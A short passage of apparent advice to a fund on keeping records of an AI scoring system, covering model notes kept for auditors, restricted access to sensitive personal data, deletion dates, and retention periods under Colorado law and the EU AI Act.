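If the model wrote notes before scoring, the fund can keep them for auditors, labelled as model output and separate from the reasons for the decision. The record also holds medical letters and details of people's homes, so the fund should limit who can open it and set a deletion date. Colorado's minimum retention period is three years, while the EU AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. An open appeal is a good reason to keep a record longer.
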